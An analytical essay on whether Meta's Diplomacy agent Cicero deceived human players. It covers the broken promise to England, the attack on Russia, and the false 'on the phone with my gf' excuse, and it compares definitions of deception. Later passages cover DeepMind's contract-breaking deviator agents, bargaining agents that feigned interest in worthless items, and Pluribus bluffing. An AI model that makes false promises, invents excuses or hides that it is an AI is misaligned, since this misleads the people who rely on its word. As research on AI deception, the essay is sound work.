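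*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero "gamed its very holey specification" against backstabbing. The specification did have a gap, because Meta tied Cicero's messages to the orders it was planning at the time but let it change those orders a minute later. But "gamed" is misleading if it suggests that Cicero learned to exploit the gap. The dialogue model did not learn from winning or losing, and the planner had no rule against backstabbing.

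### The attack on Russia

In 2022, on Twitter, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, pointed out another case. Cicero, playing Austria, had made a non-aggression agreement with Russia, a human player, and then attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me".

Park and colleagues refer readers to a video of the game. The video may be Zijlstra's *Expert Diplomacy Player vs CICERO AI* (2022), which shows a whole game with all its messages. If so, the player Cicero attacked was on the team that built it.

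The attack raises the same questions as the demilitarised zone. Cicero may have changed its plans, or it may have agreed to something that extended beyond the turn it was planning. Either way, its promise to Russia could have prevented the attack only if peace was worth nearly as much to Cicero as attacking. The exchange that Park and colleagues quote took place after the attack, so it can't show what Cicero was planning when it made the agreement.

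Park and colleagues also say that Cicero "explained its deception", but the dialogue model had no access to the planner's reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues say one of the model's common weaknesses was explaining the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. Their filter for bad explanations was unlikely to block Cicero's explanation, because it was consistent with the game.

The explanation could still have been true by coincidence. If the planner had assigned a high probability to a Russian attack, the fear of being stabbed fairly described something that had influenced Cicero's move. If the probability was low, Cicero had made up an excuse. The dialogue model could have written the same message either way, because people who have just attacked an ally often say they expected the ally to attack first. The planner's forecast for that turn would show whether the explanation was accurate, but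 Park and colleagues don't report it.

### "On the phone with my gf"

Emily Dinan, one of the Cicero paper's lead authors, posted the fourth example on Twitter with the comment "lol". Meta's systems had gone down for ten minutes during a game in which Cicero was playing France. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied, "I am on the phone with my gf".

This message was false when Cicero sent it, so a later change of plan can't explain it. It also mentions no orders, so it can't have contradicted an intent. That leaves imitation. People in online games often say why they were away, and the dialogue model had learned to write what people write. Meta's list of blocked words about personal life did not prevent the message.

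The list included "internet". If it was already in use in this game, it would have blocked a reply that blamed the internet connection, which would have been much closer to the truth.

Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem like a person in a relationship, and so more trustworthy. It may have had that effect, but Cicero's design gives little reason to think that Cicero sent the message because of it. An excuse about a phone call would probably have changed the other player's orders that turn very little, so the value-based filter is unlikely to have favoured it.

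Meta still bears some responsibility for this kind of falsehood. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to test how well Cicero could pass as a human, and they trained it on messages from people who had lives outside the game. Markus Zijlstra remembers apologies in which Cicero claimed not to have seen a message in time. These probably came from the same imitation, but they were potentially more useful to Cicero because they followed moves that the other player disliked.

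### Which explanations remain

The table compares the explanations across the four episodes.

| Possible cause | Promise to England | Demilitarised zone | Attack on Russia | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plan after a sincere promise | Possible | Plausible | Plausible | Excluded |
| Promise about later turns, copied from human habits | Excluded if the promise and the attack were in the same turn | Plausible | Plausible | Excluded |
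| Contradiction of the current plan that the filter missed | Possible | Possible, but without direct evidence | Possible for the original agreement, but without direct evidence | Excluded |
| Value-based filter removed franker messages | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Imitation on a subject outside the intent | Explains the remark about what England thinks | Not needed | Explains the reason given afterwards | Strongly supported |

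The role of the value-based filter is the hardest to judge. The filter never wrote a message, so it can't be the only source of any of these statements, but it could have determined which of several messages a player received. To find out whether it did, researchers would need the candidates Cicero discarded as well as the one it sent.

Meta's team had answered the general charge of deception before Park and colleagues published. In an online question session on 8 December 2022, the team said that Cicero may change its mind but doesn't intentionally lie. MetaAI_Official added that the best Diplomacy players lie very infrequently because lying destroys trust. Goff's remark that Cicero usually gave honest answers about its plans is part of the same defence.

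These replies reasonably explain the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia. They may also explain the promise to England, though Meta would need to show the plans behind the messages to establish that. They don't explain the phone call. Cicero's statement about it was false, and no plan had ever made it true, though Meta could say that Cicero did not intend to mislead anyone.

### What the critics' selection can establish

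Park and colleagues say they found "numerous examples" of deception and refer to two further cases of premeditated deception in their supplement. They don't say in the main text how many promises they examined or how many of those Cicero kept. Their Alignment Forum post labels the North Sea transcript "Selected messages".

Selected examples can refute Lewis's claim that all of Cicero's messages matched its plans, because one message that contradicted Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it would be enough. Bakhtin and colleagues had already acknowledged that some messages did not match. But Park and colleagues also say that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances stopped serving its goal. That is partly a claim about how often Cicero betrayed them, which examples chosen because they show betrayal can't establish.

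Meta's filter test gives a very rough idea of how many contradictions to expect. If about 1% of Cicero's messages contradicted its plan, the 5,277 messages it sent in the league would include about 50. Critics could find plenty of striking examples among these even if the other 99% matched the plan. In their own games, Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured fewer than one broken commitment per hundred messages from Cicero to people. Neither figure covers invented excuses, misleading silences or false claims about other players, so the total number of misleading messages could be considerably higher.

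Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. This is possible, particularly if England left itself exposed because it trusted France. But Cicero's planning was strong enough to win games in other ways, and a single victory can't show how much the disputed messages contributed. A more informative test would compare Cicero's results after it broke promises with its results in similar positions where it kept its word.

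The released records are incomplete too. According to Meta's notes on the code, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the game files include only conversations with players who agreed to their release. The files for game 438141 include Cicero's conversations with England, Germany and Russia, but not those with Austria, Italy and Turkey. A message from any of these last three could have changed Cicero's plan after its promise to England, and the released files would not show it.

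Researchers could test the competing explanations by replaying the turn, since Meta released Cicero's code and offered access to its models. They could run the planner many times at the point where Cicero made its promise and count how often it chose to support England. A result near zero would favour the critics' account, and a high one would make a sincere promise more plausible. The missing conversations would limit the test, and it could give only a probability because the planner samples randomly. Meta would have to publish the intent behind the message to England, if it kept a record, to show what Cicero planned when it wrote it.

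## Whether Cicero's conduct counts as deception

Meta and its critics define deception differently, so they could agree about every plan Cicero made and still disagree about whether it deceived anyone. Most of Cicero's broken promises count as deception if the test is what listeners end up believing, but most probably don't if the test is what the speaker intends.

### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

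Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They worded the definition to apply to AI systems whether or not those systems have beliefs and goals. Their rule of thumb is that, for managing risk, what matters is whether a system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

The definition fits Cicero's broken promises well. Cicero's planner maximised expected score and gave past dialogue little weight, so it dropped a promise whenever another move looked modestly better. Players who had relied on the promise then held a false belief. This could happen regularly without anyone at Meta intending it, and Park and colleagues include patterns that result from optimising for something other than truth. By this standard, the broken promises count as deception even though Cicero planned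 to keep them when it made them.

The rule of thumb gives a different result than the definition for sincere promises that Cicero later broke, which is the case Meta's defence depends on. If a human player promises England support, means it, and then sends the fleet elsewhere because of a new threat, most people would call that player unreliable, but not deceptive.

It is also unclear what "systematic" should mean here. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, Cicero and the human players broke about the same number of commitments per game. If that rate makes Cicero deceptive, then ordinary Diplomacy players are too. That may well be true, but it makes the charge against Cicero less striking.

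Cicero's excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend is harder to classify. Park and colleagues include imitating text among the outcomes an AI system might pursue instead of truth, so they could count the excuse as deception. But they exclude confabulations, the false statements that chatbots make by mistake, because these don't involve systematic manipulation. The excuse fits both descriptions, since the dialogue model wrote what people tend to write and the result was false.

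Park and colleagues' most serious charge is premeditated deception, and this definition isn't enough to support it. They say that Cicero made a commitment to England that it "never intended to keep". That is a claim about Cicero's plans at the time, so it can't be established by what England ended up believing.

### Lying and the intention to deceive

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted one is that a person lies when they make a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. Deceiving someone, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing them to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all.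 If Cicero warned France about a real German army to draw French units away from Belgium, it would be paltering, or misleading someone with the truth.

These definitions require the speaker to have beliefs and intentions, and it is controversial whether a program can have either. Park and colleagues defend the idea that it can in an appendix, using functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of. On one version, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them helps explain how it acts. A stricter version, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, also requires internal states that can be true or false and that cause behaviour.

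Cicero's planned orders come fairly close to the stricter standard. They represent moves on the board, they can match or fail to match what Cicero later does, and they affect both its messages and its orders. So it is reasonable to say that Cicero planned one thing and promised another, if that is what its records show.

Cicero's phone-call excuse doesn't meet even the looser standard. Park and colleagues attribute it to Cicero's goal of winning by building trust. If they were right, Cicero would have written something else in a game where trust was worthless. But the dialogue model learned only to imitate people, so it would probably have written the same excuse.

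A formal definition makes this kind of test precise. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate an account that Ward had developed with other colleagues. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The account defines belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is so when the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

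Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak.

If defenders always stand their ground, the attacker does best to attack only those who retreat. A weak defender then gets 2 points for standing its ground and 1 for retreating, so it stands its ground. It does this to prevent the attack, because if the attacker were certain not to attack, it would retreat and get 3 points. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, and the defender knows it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

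Cicero's dialogue model fails the same test because it wrote by imitation and did not compare the effects of different messages, but the value-based filter passes because it scored messages by how the recipient would probably respond. If the recipient's orders had been fixed in advance, every candidate message would have had the same score and the filter would have dropped none. So when the filter did drop a message, it was because of the message's expected effect on the recipient's decision.

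Under the formal definition, Cicero's most quoted falsehood, the phone call, is probably not deception. But Cicero may have deceived England merely by not mentioning the coming German invasion, if the filter discarded franker messages and England left itself exposed as a result.

### Changing one's mind

If Cicero planned to support England when it promised to, the third condition is not met and the promise was not deceptive when Cicero made it. It is less clear whether Cicero deceived England afterwards. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that one can deceive by omission, for instance by letting someone go on believing something false. After Cicero changed its plan, England still believed the old promise, and Cicero often sent no correction.

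This silence counts as deception only if deception can be unintentional. The component that decided when Cicero should write did not use Cicero's planned moves, so it could not have kept quiet to hide a change of plan. Chisholm and Feehan allow for unintentional deception, and on that view the silence qualifies. Many other philosophers would say that Cicero misled England without deceiving it.

*We need to talk about Cicero* raises a deeper objection to the sincerity defence. The essay accepts that each of Cicero's messages could have matched its plan at that moment, but calls it absurd to think about deception this way, because an intention has to be reasonably stable. It compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone and are then offered a dream job in another town. One tells the flatmate immediately, and the other says nothing for weeks. Both have changed their minds,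 but only the first behaves as we expect an honest person to.

The objection is good because it identifies a false belief that Meta's defence leaves out. Someone who hears "I will support you" learns what the speaker plans now, but also expects the speaker not to abandon the plan for a small gain. Cicero's planner could drop a promise for an advantage of about a tenth of an average player's score. England could therefore understand Cicero's current plan but badly overestimate how long it would last. This still is not premeditated deception, because Cicero had no representation of how firm its promises sounded and so could not have planned to exaggerate their firmness.

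### Manipulation and hidden aims

Manipulation is a broader idea than deception, because it doesn't have to involve false beliefs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe it along four dimensions:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people improves the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
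- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Cicero's dialogue model had no incentive to influence anyone, since its training rewarded only the accurate prediction of human messages. Carroll and colleagues warn that examining a system's objective is not enough, because a model can also learn manipulative behaviour from its training data. The value-based filter and the choice of moves to propose do show intent, because both compared expected scores. The harm to a player who trusted Cicero and lost centres was a worse result in the game, with nothing at stake outside it.

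The definitions differ most over covertness. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know someone is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. Diplomacy players know that everyone who writes to them wants to win. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Cicero's ordinary negotiation hardly meets that definition because, although its plans were secret, the game's rules stated its objective.

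Manipulation may not have to be covert, however. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is going on. Cicero's reply to Russia might be manipulative in this way, since it blamed Cicero's attack on the stab Cicero expected from Russia.

The table shows how each of the three approaches classifies the disputed episodes, assuming Cicero's behaviour was regular enough to count as systematic. Where the cause of a message is uncertain, the table gives a separate verdict for each possible cause.

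| Episode | Behavioural definition (Park and colleagues) | Formal, intention-based definition (Sahbane and colleagues) | Manipulation (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to England, if Cicero planned to keep it at the time | Deception | Not deception | Weak case |
| Promise to England, if Cicero already planned to break it | Deception | Deception, if the filter kept the promise for its effect on England | Strong case, on the same condition |
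| Silence about the German invasion, if the filter removed franker messages | Deception | Deception | Strong case |
| Peace agreements with England and Russia, if copied from human habits | Deception where Cicero broke them | Not deception, since Cicero had not yet planned the later turns | Weak case |
| The phone call | Deception, if imitation counts | Not deception | Weak case, since no planning lay behind it |

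A few philosophers would judge the phone call more harshly. Thomas Carson, for example, allows that someone can lie by vouching for a false statement they don't believe, even if they don't think it is false. Cicero had no information about any phone call, so it can't have believed the story. The story would be a lie on Carson's definition only if a program can vouch for what it says, which is a separate question.

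### The defence from the rules of the game

A natural response to all this is that Diplomacy is a game about lying. Meta AI itself describes it as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*, and nobody accuses a poker player of wrongdoing for bluffing. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under the rules of Diplomacy, players may say anything, and no agreement is binding.
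2. People who join a game know this and choose to play.
3. People who knowingly and voluntarily take a risk have no complaint when the risk materialises, as long as it was fair to expose them to it.
4. Cicero's broken promises and false statements were among the risks these players took.
5. Therefore Cicero's conduct wronged nobody.

The first two premises are fairly safe. The third has a long history in business ethics. Albert Carr compared bluffing in business to bluffing in poker, which he said "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" (quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). People often defend this view by appealing to consent, but Sherwood (2021), in *A lie is a lie*, rejects it for business negotiation. He argues that if negotiators openly agreed to lie to each other, their talks would lose almost all meaning, so they can't have agreed to it tacitly either.

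*Lying about reservation prices in business negotiation* (2023) answers with the example of *Liar, Liar*, a parlour game whose rules require players to lie. Players can agree to hear some lies without knowing which statements will be false, and the game still works. Diplomacy players likewise expect some broken promises and still find it worthwhile to negotiate.

The essay also argues that consent isn't necessary. In its example, a man joins a poker game after announcing that he objects to lying and does not consent to it. The other players may still bluff him, because he assumed the risk by joining a game he knows involves bluffing, and it would be unfair to make them change it for him. The third premise is therefore plausible for Diplomacy, even for players who dislike being lied to.

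The fourth premise is weaker, because accepting an activity doesn't mean accepting everything that might happen during it. In another of the essay's examples, a passenger who accepts a lift has not agreed to a drunk driver. Diplomacy players clearly take the risk that an ally will betray them, but it is less clear that they take the risk that the ally is a computer program claiming to have a girlfriend. The rules probably allowed the lie itself, but players can't knowingly take a risk they are unaware of.

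Apart from this complication, the argument succeeds. Cicero's broken promises about moves wronged nobody, or at least no more than a human player's would have. But this doesn't show that Cicero was honest. A poker player who bluffs is trying to make the others believe something false, even though the rules allow it. Someone who replies that lying is part of the game is no longer defending Meta's claim, which was about honesty.

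A more ambitious version of the defence would avoid this problem by denying that bluffs are lies. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) considers a seller who says that $90,000 is the lowest price they will accept for a house, when they would take $80,000. He argues that such bluffs typically aren't lies, although they count as lies under standard definitions. In later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits are not vouching for what they say. If Diplomacy players never vouch for their promises either, Cicero could break any number of them without lying.

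But people who play Diplomacy often believe each other, and alliances work only because they do. A player who says "I will support you into Belgium" is asking the other player to risk an army on that promise. If players weren't vouching for what they said, it would also have been pointless for Meta to try to make Cicero honest, or to announce that it had succeeded.

*We need to talk about Cicero* reaches a similar conclusion. It regards lying in a game that rewards lying as banal at worst, but considers it terrible safety practice for developers to explain the lies away. This is a fair criticism of Mike Lewis's claim that all of Cicero's messages matched its current plans, but it is less fair to the technical paper, in which the researchers acknowledged exceptions.

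### Keeping Cicero's identity secret

The players in Meta's league did not know that one of their opponents was a program. The researchers chose not to tell them, and Cicero had no component for deciding whether to reveal it. Whether the researchers' choice was justified has little to do with whether Cicero kept its promises.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about Cicero beforehand. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human when nobody had been warned, and they expected disclosure to prevent a fair test of its play. People treat conversational programs differently from other people, and players who knew about Cicero might have tried to identify it and then favoured or attacked it.

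Later evidence supports the second reason. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, where everyone knew that a computer was taking part, people lied to Cicero more than to each other. According to an article from the Information Sciences Institute, they lied to it more once they had recognised it as an AI. On the traditional definition, a false promise to something the speaker knows is a program isn't a lie, because a liar has to believe they are addressing a person.

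The players were partly informed. The webDiplomacy site told its users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI agents in certain game modes. After the experiment, Meta's researchers told all participants that they had played against an AI. They asked permission to publish the conversations and gave players ways to contact them directly.

These steps answer only some of the possible objections. The general notice may even have misled some readers, since saying that certain modes include AI agents could suggest that other games don't. Asking for consent afterwards protected the players' control over their messages, but by then they had already taken part in the experiment.

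The evidence that disclosure changes how people play also counts against hiding that Cicero was an AI. If players would have trusted Cicero less, or attacked it, had they known, then its identity mattered to their decisions, and the researchers withheld it for that reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't consent to influence they are unaware of, and they list not knowing that an AI system is operating at all as one thing that might make influence covert.

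By the definitions above, this may be the clearest case of intentional deception, and Meta's researchers were responsible for it. They knew that players would probably take Cicero for a human, let them believe it, and aimed in part to see whether the belief would last. They could reply that the notice had told players about AI research, and that keeping someone in ignorance is not the same as deceiving them. That reply is weaker for the player who asked Cicero where it had been, because Cicero gave a false answer that only made sense coming from a human.

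The harm was small because the participants risked only their results and the time they spent playing, but the precedent matters more. Park and colleagues call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from people. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves mention compulsory disclosure in commercial and political uses as a protection against manipulative chatbots.

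Meta could have told the league's players that some games might include a program, without saying which. This would have let them make an informed choice about taking part while keeping each game partly blind. It would also have distracted them from the game, since players in the later study knew this much and spent part of their effort trying to find the machine.

### What would settle premeditation

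Anyone with the records could check whether Cicero ever made a promise it already planned to break, by comparing what it said, planned and did. The comparison is unusually straightforward because Cicero's plans are lists of orders in the same notation as the orders it finally submits.

Let *o* be the order that Cicero promises, *P* the planned orders on which it based the message, and *F* its final orders for that turn. Then

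- Cicero sincerely promised and later changed its plan if *o* ∈ *P* and *o* ∉ *F*.
- Cicero made a premeditated false promise and carried it through if *o* ∉ *P* and *o* ∉ *F*.

Promises about particular units can be checked unambiguously against the plan *P*, because a complete plan gives each unit exactly one order. If Cicero promises that a fleet will support England, but the fleet's order in *P* is to attack Belgium, the promise contradicts the plan. *P* has to come from the machine that wrote the message, because the machines handling Cicero's other conversations might have had different plans at the time.

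Wongkamjan and colleagues had most of the data this requires for their 24 games, including Cicero's logged intents, but they compared promises only with final orders. Adding *P* to the comparison would distinguish changes of plan from false promises.

The test would not cover some promises. An offer of friendship does not specify an order. A promise to keep a zone demilitarised covers later turns, for which the planner had not yet made a decision to compare with the promise. Conditional promises, such as one to defend England if anyone invades, would need a human reader to work out which orders would honour them.

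If Cicero's promise contradicted its plan, that would show premeditation, but not that Cicero made the promise in order to mislead. The dialogue model might have made a mistake. To find out, researchers would need the other candidate messages and the scores that the value-based filter gave them. They could then rerun the choice with England's response held fixed, as in the formal test for intention. If this made Cicero less likely to send the false promise, then the promise's effect on England was part of the reason Cicero sent it.

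Researchers should also check every testable promise, not only those critics have picked out. If the contradictions were random errors, they should be about as common in messages to players Cicero was helping as in messages to players it was about to attack. A higher rate among intended victims would be more troubling but not conclusive, because the dialogue model was probably less accurate anyway when Cicero's plans were hostile.

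Even a promise that matched the plan might not have been firm. Suppose researchers reran the planner from the moment of the promise, and it chose to support England in 55 runs out of 100 and to attack in the other 45. If the run used in the actual game had chosen support, Cicero's promise would have matched its plan, and Lewis's statement would be true of it. But England would still have been relying on a planner that was almost as likely to choose an attack.

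## When the rules of a game reward broken promises

Diplomacy gives every player reasons to break promises, however that player chooses moves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), working mainly at the AI company DeepMind, measured how strong those reasons are in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. They built Diplomacy agents that make agreements in a formal notation instead of English. A program can check such an agreement against the players' orders, so nobody has to interpret what a player meant.

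### Agreements without language

The agents began as a no-press program that had learned by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues froze what it had learned and added a way to negotiate. An agreement, which they call a contract, restricts what two players may do on the coming turn. They tested two protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal:** two players can agree only to peace. Neither may then move into a region the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.
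- **Propose-Choose:** each player can offer every other player a contract that fixes all the orders of both. Each then picks one contract from those it has made or received, and a contract takes effect only if both players pick it.

To decide whether to offer peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its chances of winning. Contracts over exact orders are harder, because the agent has to find one that the other player will also want. It looks for the contract with the highest value of

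(d₁ − b₁) · (d₂ − b₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and b₁ and b₂ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing the gains from a deal. Suppose one contract would raise the two players' chances by 3 points and 1 point, and another would raise each by 2 points. The products are 3 and 4, so the agent prefers the even deal. A player who could get a good deal elsewhere has a higher b and so needs a better offer.

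At first the agents had to keep their contracts. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, and under the Mutual Proposal protocol they won up to 56% more often. Nobody has shown that Cicero's messages to people helped it that much, but Cicero's partners had no guarantee that it would do what it said.

### What breaking an agreement gains

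Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" makes contracts like any other agent, then chooses its orders as if it had made none. A "Conditional Deviator" works out its best orders on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain anything by doing so. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

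Like the Conditional Deviator, Cicero's planner chooses orders mainly for their expected score. But Cicero normally promises the orders it has just chosen as its best, so it has to change its plan before it breaks a promise about the current turn. A Conditional Deviator can agree to a contract and break it even when nothing has changed.

The deviators' results show how much agents gain by breaking promises to partners who never learn from it. The researchers wrote the deviators' rules, so the results don't show that the agents discovered deception.

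### Punishing the agent that broke its word

Two further kinds of agent keep their own contracts and respond when a partner breaks one. A "Binary Negotiator" makes no more contracts with that partner for the rest of the game. A "Sanctioning Agent" goes further and tries to make the partner lose. It chooses the orders with the highest value of

V<sub>own</sub> − α · V<sub>deviator</sub>, with α = 1

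where each V is a player's estimated chance of winning. Suppose France has broken a contract with England. One set of English orders would leave England with a 20% chance and France with 15%, and another would leave them with 18% and 8%. An ordinary agent takes the first. A Sanctioning Agent takes the second, because 18 − 8 is more than 20 − 15, and so gives up two points of its own to cost France seven.

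Refusing further contracts with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, though they could still win more often when few players refused. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Only the victims of a broken contract punished it, so deterrence did not require a public record of who had betrayed whom.

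But a deviator that breaks contracts for any small gain is easy to deter, so Kramár and colleagues built a "Learned Deviator". It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
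|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games when each opponent wins 14.3%. That may overstate the gain. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, running more than 40,000 games for each, and chose the best pair. With that many games, chance alone can move a win rate of 14% by a third of a percentage point. If the final figures rest on a similar number of games, the true advantage could be close to zero. The high share of wins in games with a breach is weak evidence that breaking contracts helps a player win, because the Learned Deviator waited for positions in which its opponents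 could do little to stop it.

### Why the last turn matters

The Learned Deviator's timing follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that breaking a promise gains a player g at once, and that the victim's help would have been worth c on each of the n turns that remain. If the victim never helps again, keeping the promise pays as long as

n · c > g

If breaking a promise gains a player 2 points and the other player's help is worth half a point per turn, the player should keep the promise while more than four turns remain. On the last turn there is no future help to lose, so any gain favours breaking it. If both players foresee this, keeping a promise on the turn before also protects no later cooperation, and the same reasoning can apply to every earlier turn.

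Cooperation didn't collapse in this way in the experiments because the Sanctioning Agents' rules make them keep their contracts and punish breaches, even when punishing hurts their own chances. Agents that kept learning might stop doing this. An agent could gain by leaving the punishment to others or by breaking a contract late in the game, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that their sanctioning population is only near an equilibrium. Cooperation can be fully stable when the same players repeat a simpler game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing several games of Diplomacy against the same opponents would strengthen the incentive to cooperate, and that a system for tracking reputations might too, but they tested neither.

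### How often people lie and betray

People playing Diplomacy tell the truth most of the time, by their own account. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had players in twelve games mark which of their own messages were lies. The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages, or 4.9%, according to a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues. That is about ten lies per player in each game. Besides lies about moves, the analysis found 28 that feigned trust or loyalty, 27 false excuses and 24 cases of withholding information, and most of the rest were uncategorized. Human players therefore also invented excuses, as Cicero did, but they did so rarely.

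A player who rarely lies can still betray others a great deal, because one well-timed lie can be enough for a stab. Some lies come after the betrayal. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention that a player may cover up a broken commitment by claiming to have typed the order wrong.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for warning signs of betrayal in 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. They counted two players as friends if their orders showed them repeatedly supporting each other over at least three seasons. A friendship ended in betrayal if it broke down into at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first. The researchers then compared each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in the game, that did not end in betrayal.

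The eventual betrayers wrote more positively than their victims and made fewer references to future plans. They were slightly more polite on average, but became less polite just before the attack. Their victims grew more polite and made more requests as the betrayal approached. Niculae and colleagues suggest that betrayers may be overcompensating for what they are about to do.

These signs are too weak to protect players. A classifier that used them distinguished friendships that ended in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. In picking out the last friendly season before a betrayal, it achieved an F-score of 0.31, while flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. The victims evidently missed the signs too, since they were still helping their betrayers, but the study had selected cases where the victim was still helping. Like the count of broken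 commitments in Cicero's games, the study also can't distinguish players who planned a betrayal from those who changed their minds.

The same records suggest that betrayal has lasting consequences. Friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile relationships were to turn friendly. Pairs who had fought for two seasons made peace only 7% of the time, and pairs who had fought for more than ten seasons only 5%. This looks like the punishment in Kramár and colleagues' experiments, although some pairs may have kept fighting only because each held territory the other needed. Friendships of two seasons ended 35% of the time, compared with 23% for those of ten or more.

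### Bargainers that asked for what they didn't want

Cicero's dialogue model could copy deceit from human examples. Two other narrow systems help show whether a program needs such examples to deceive. The earlier one came from the same company, then called Facebook. Its lead researcher, Mike Lewis, later worked on Cicero and defended its honesty.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide a handful of books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages. The full set was worth 10 points to each side, but the two sides valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If the two failed to agree, both got nothing. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people.

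The researchers then used two methods to make the agents pursue points. In reinforcement learning, an agent earned points by bargaining with a fixed copy of the imitation model. In "rollouts", an agent wrote ten candidate messages during a live conversation, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected points.

In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to an agent that used both methods, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It offered its human partner the ball in return for everything else. When the partner refused, it asked for the hats alone, and the partner accepted. The agent got all 10 points by appearing to give up books it had no use for, and the partner got 6.

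Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of this tactic and say their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The people in the training data were generally honest, and the researchers note that a model of human messages would tend to give a deceptive message a low probability even where it would earn more points. This supports their explanation, but "generally honest" people may still have bluffed sometimes, and the agents may have copied them. The researchers don't report how often the pure imitation model asked for worthless items, which is the comparison needed to show that the pursuit of points caused the behaviour.

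Another habit is easier to connect with the points. The agents often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, messages that opened this way usually came near the end, and partners rarely bargained further. Lewis and colleagues think the agents had learned that the words made an offer more likely to succeed, whether or not they had agreed to anything.

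Real people were less compliant than the simulated partner. Against them, the imitation agent reached a deal 76.5% of the time and the agent with both methods only 57.2%, because people preferred to walk away from a stubborn opponent even though that left them with no points. The agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points when it got a deal, but only 4.6 across all conversations, about the same as the imitation agent's 4.7. Its training partner seldom walked away, so it had not learned that stubbornness could lose it the deal. Cicero's planner looks only one turn ahead, so it similarly leaves out the lasting anger that a broken promise can cause.

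### Bluffing with no one to imitate

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and Noam Brown later worked on Cicero. Pluribus learned through self-play without human examples, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more it would have won by acting differently at each decision. It added these differences to running totals, called regrets, and then chose actions with higher totals more often.

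That process leads to bluffing because a player who bets only with good cards is easy to read. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round. The opponent must pay $100 to call, and wins $200 if the bet was a bluff. If a fraction q of such bets are bluffs, and the opponent loses to all the others, calling is worth on average

200q − 100(1 − q)
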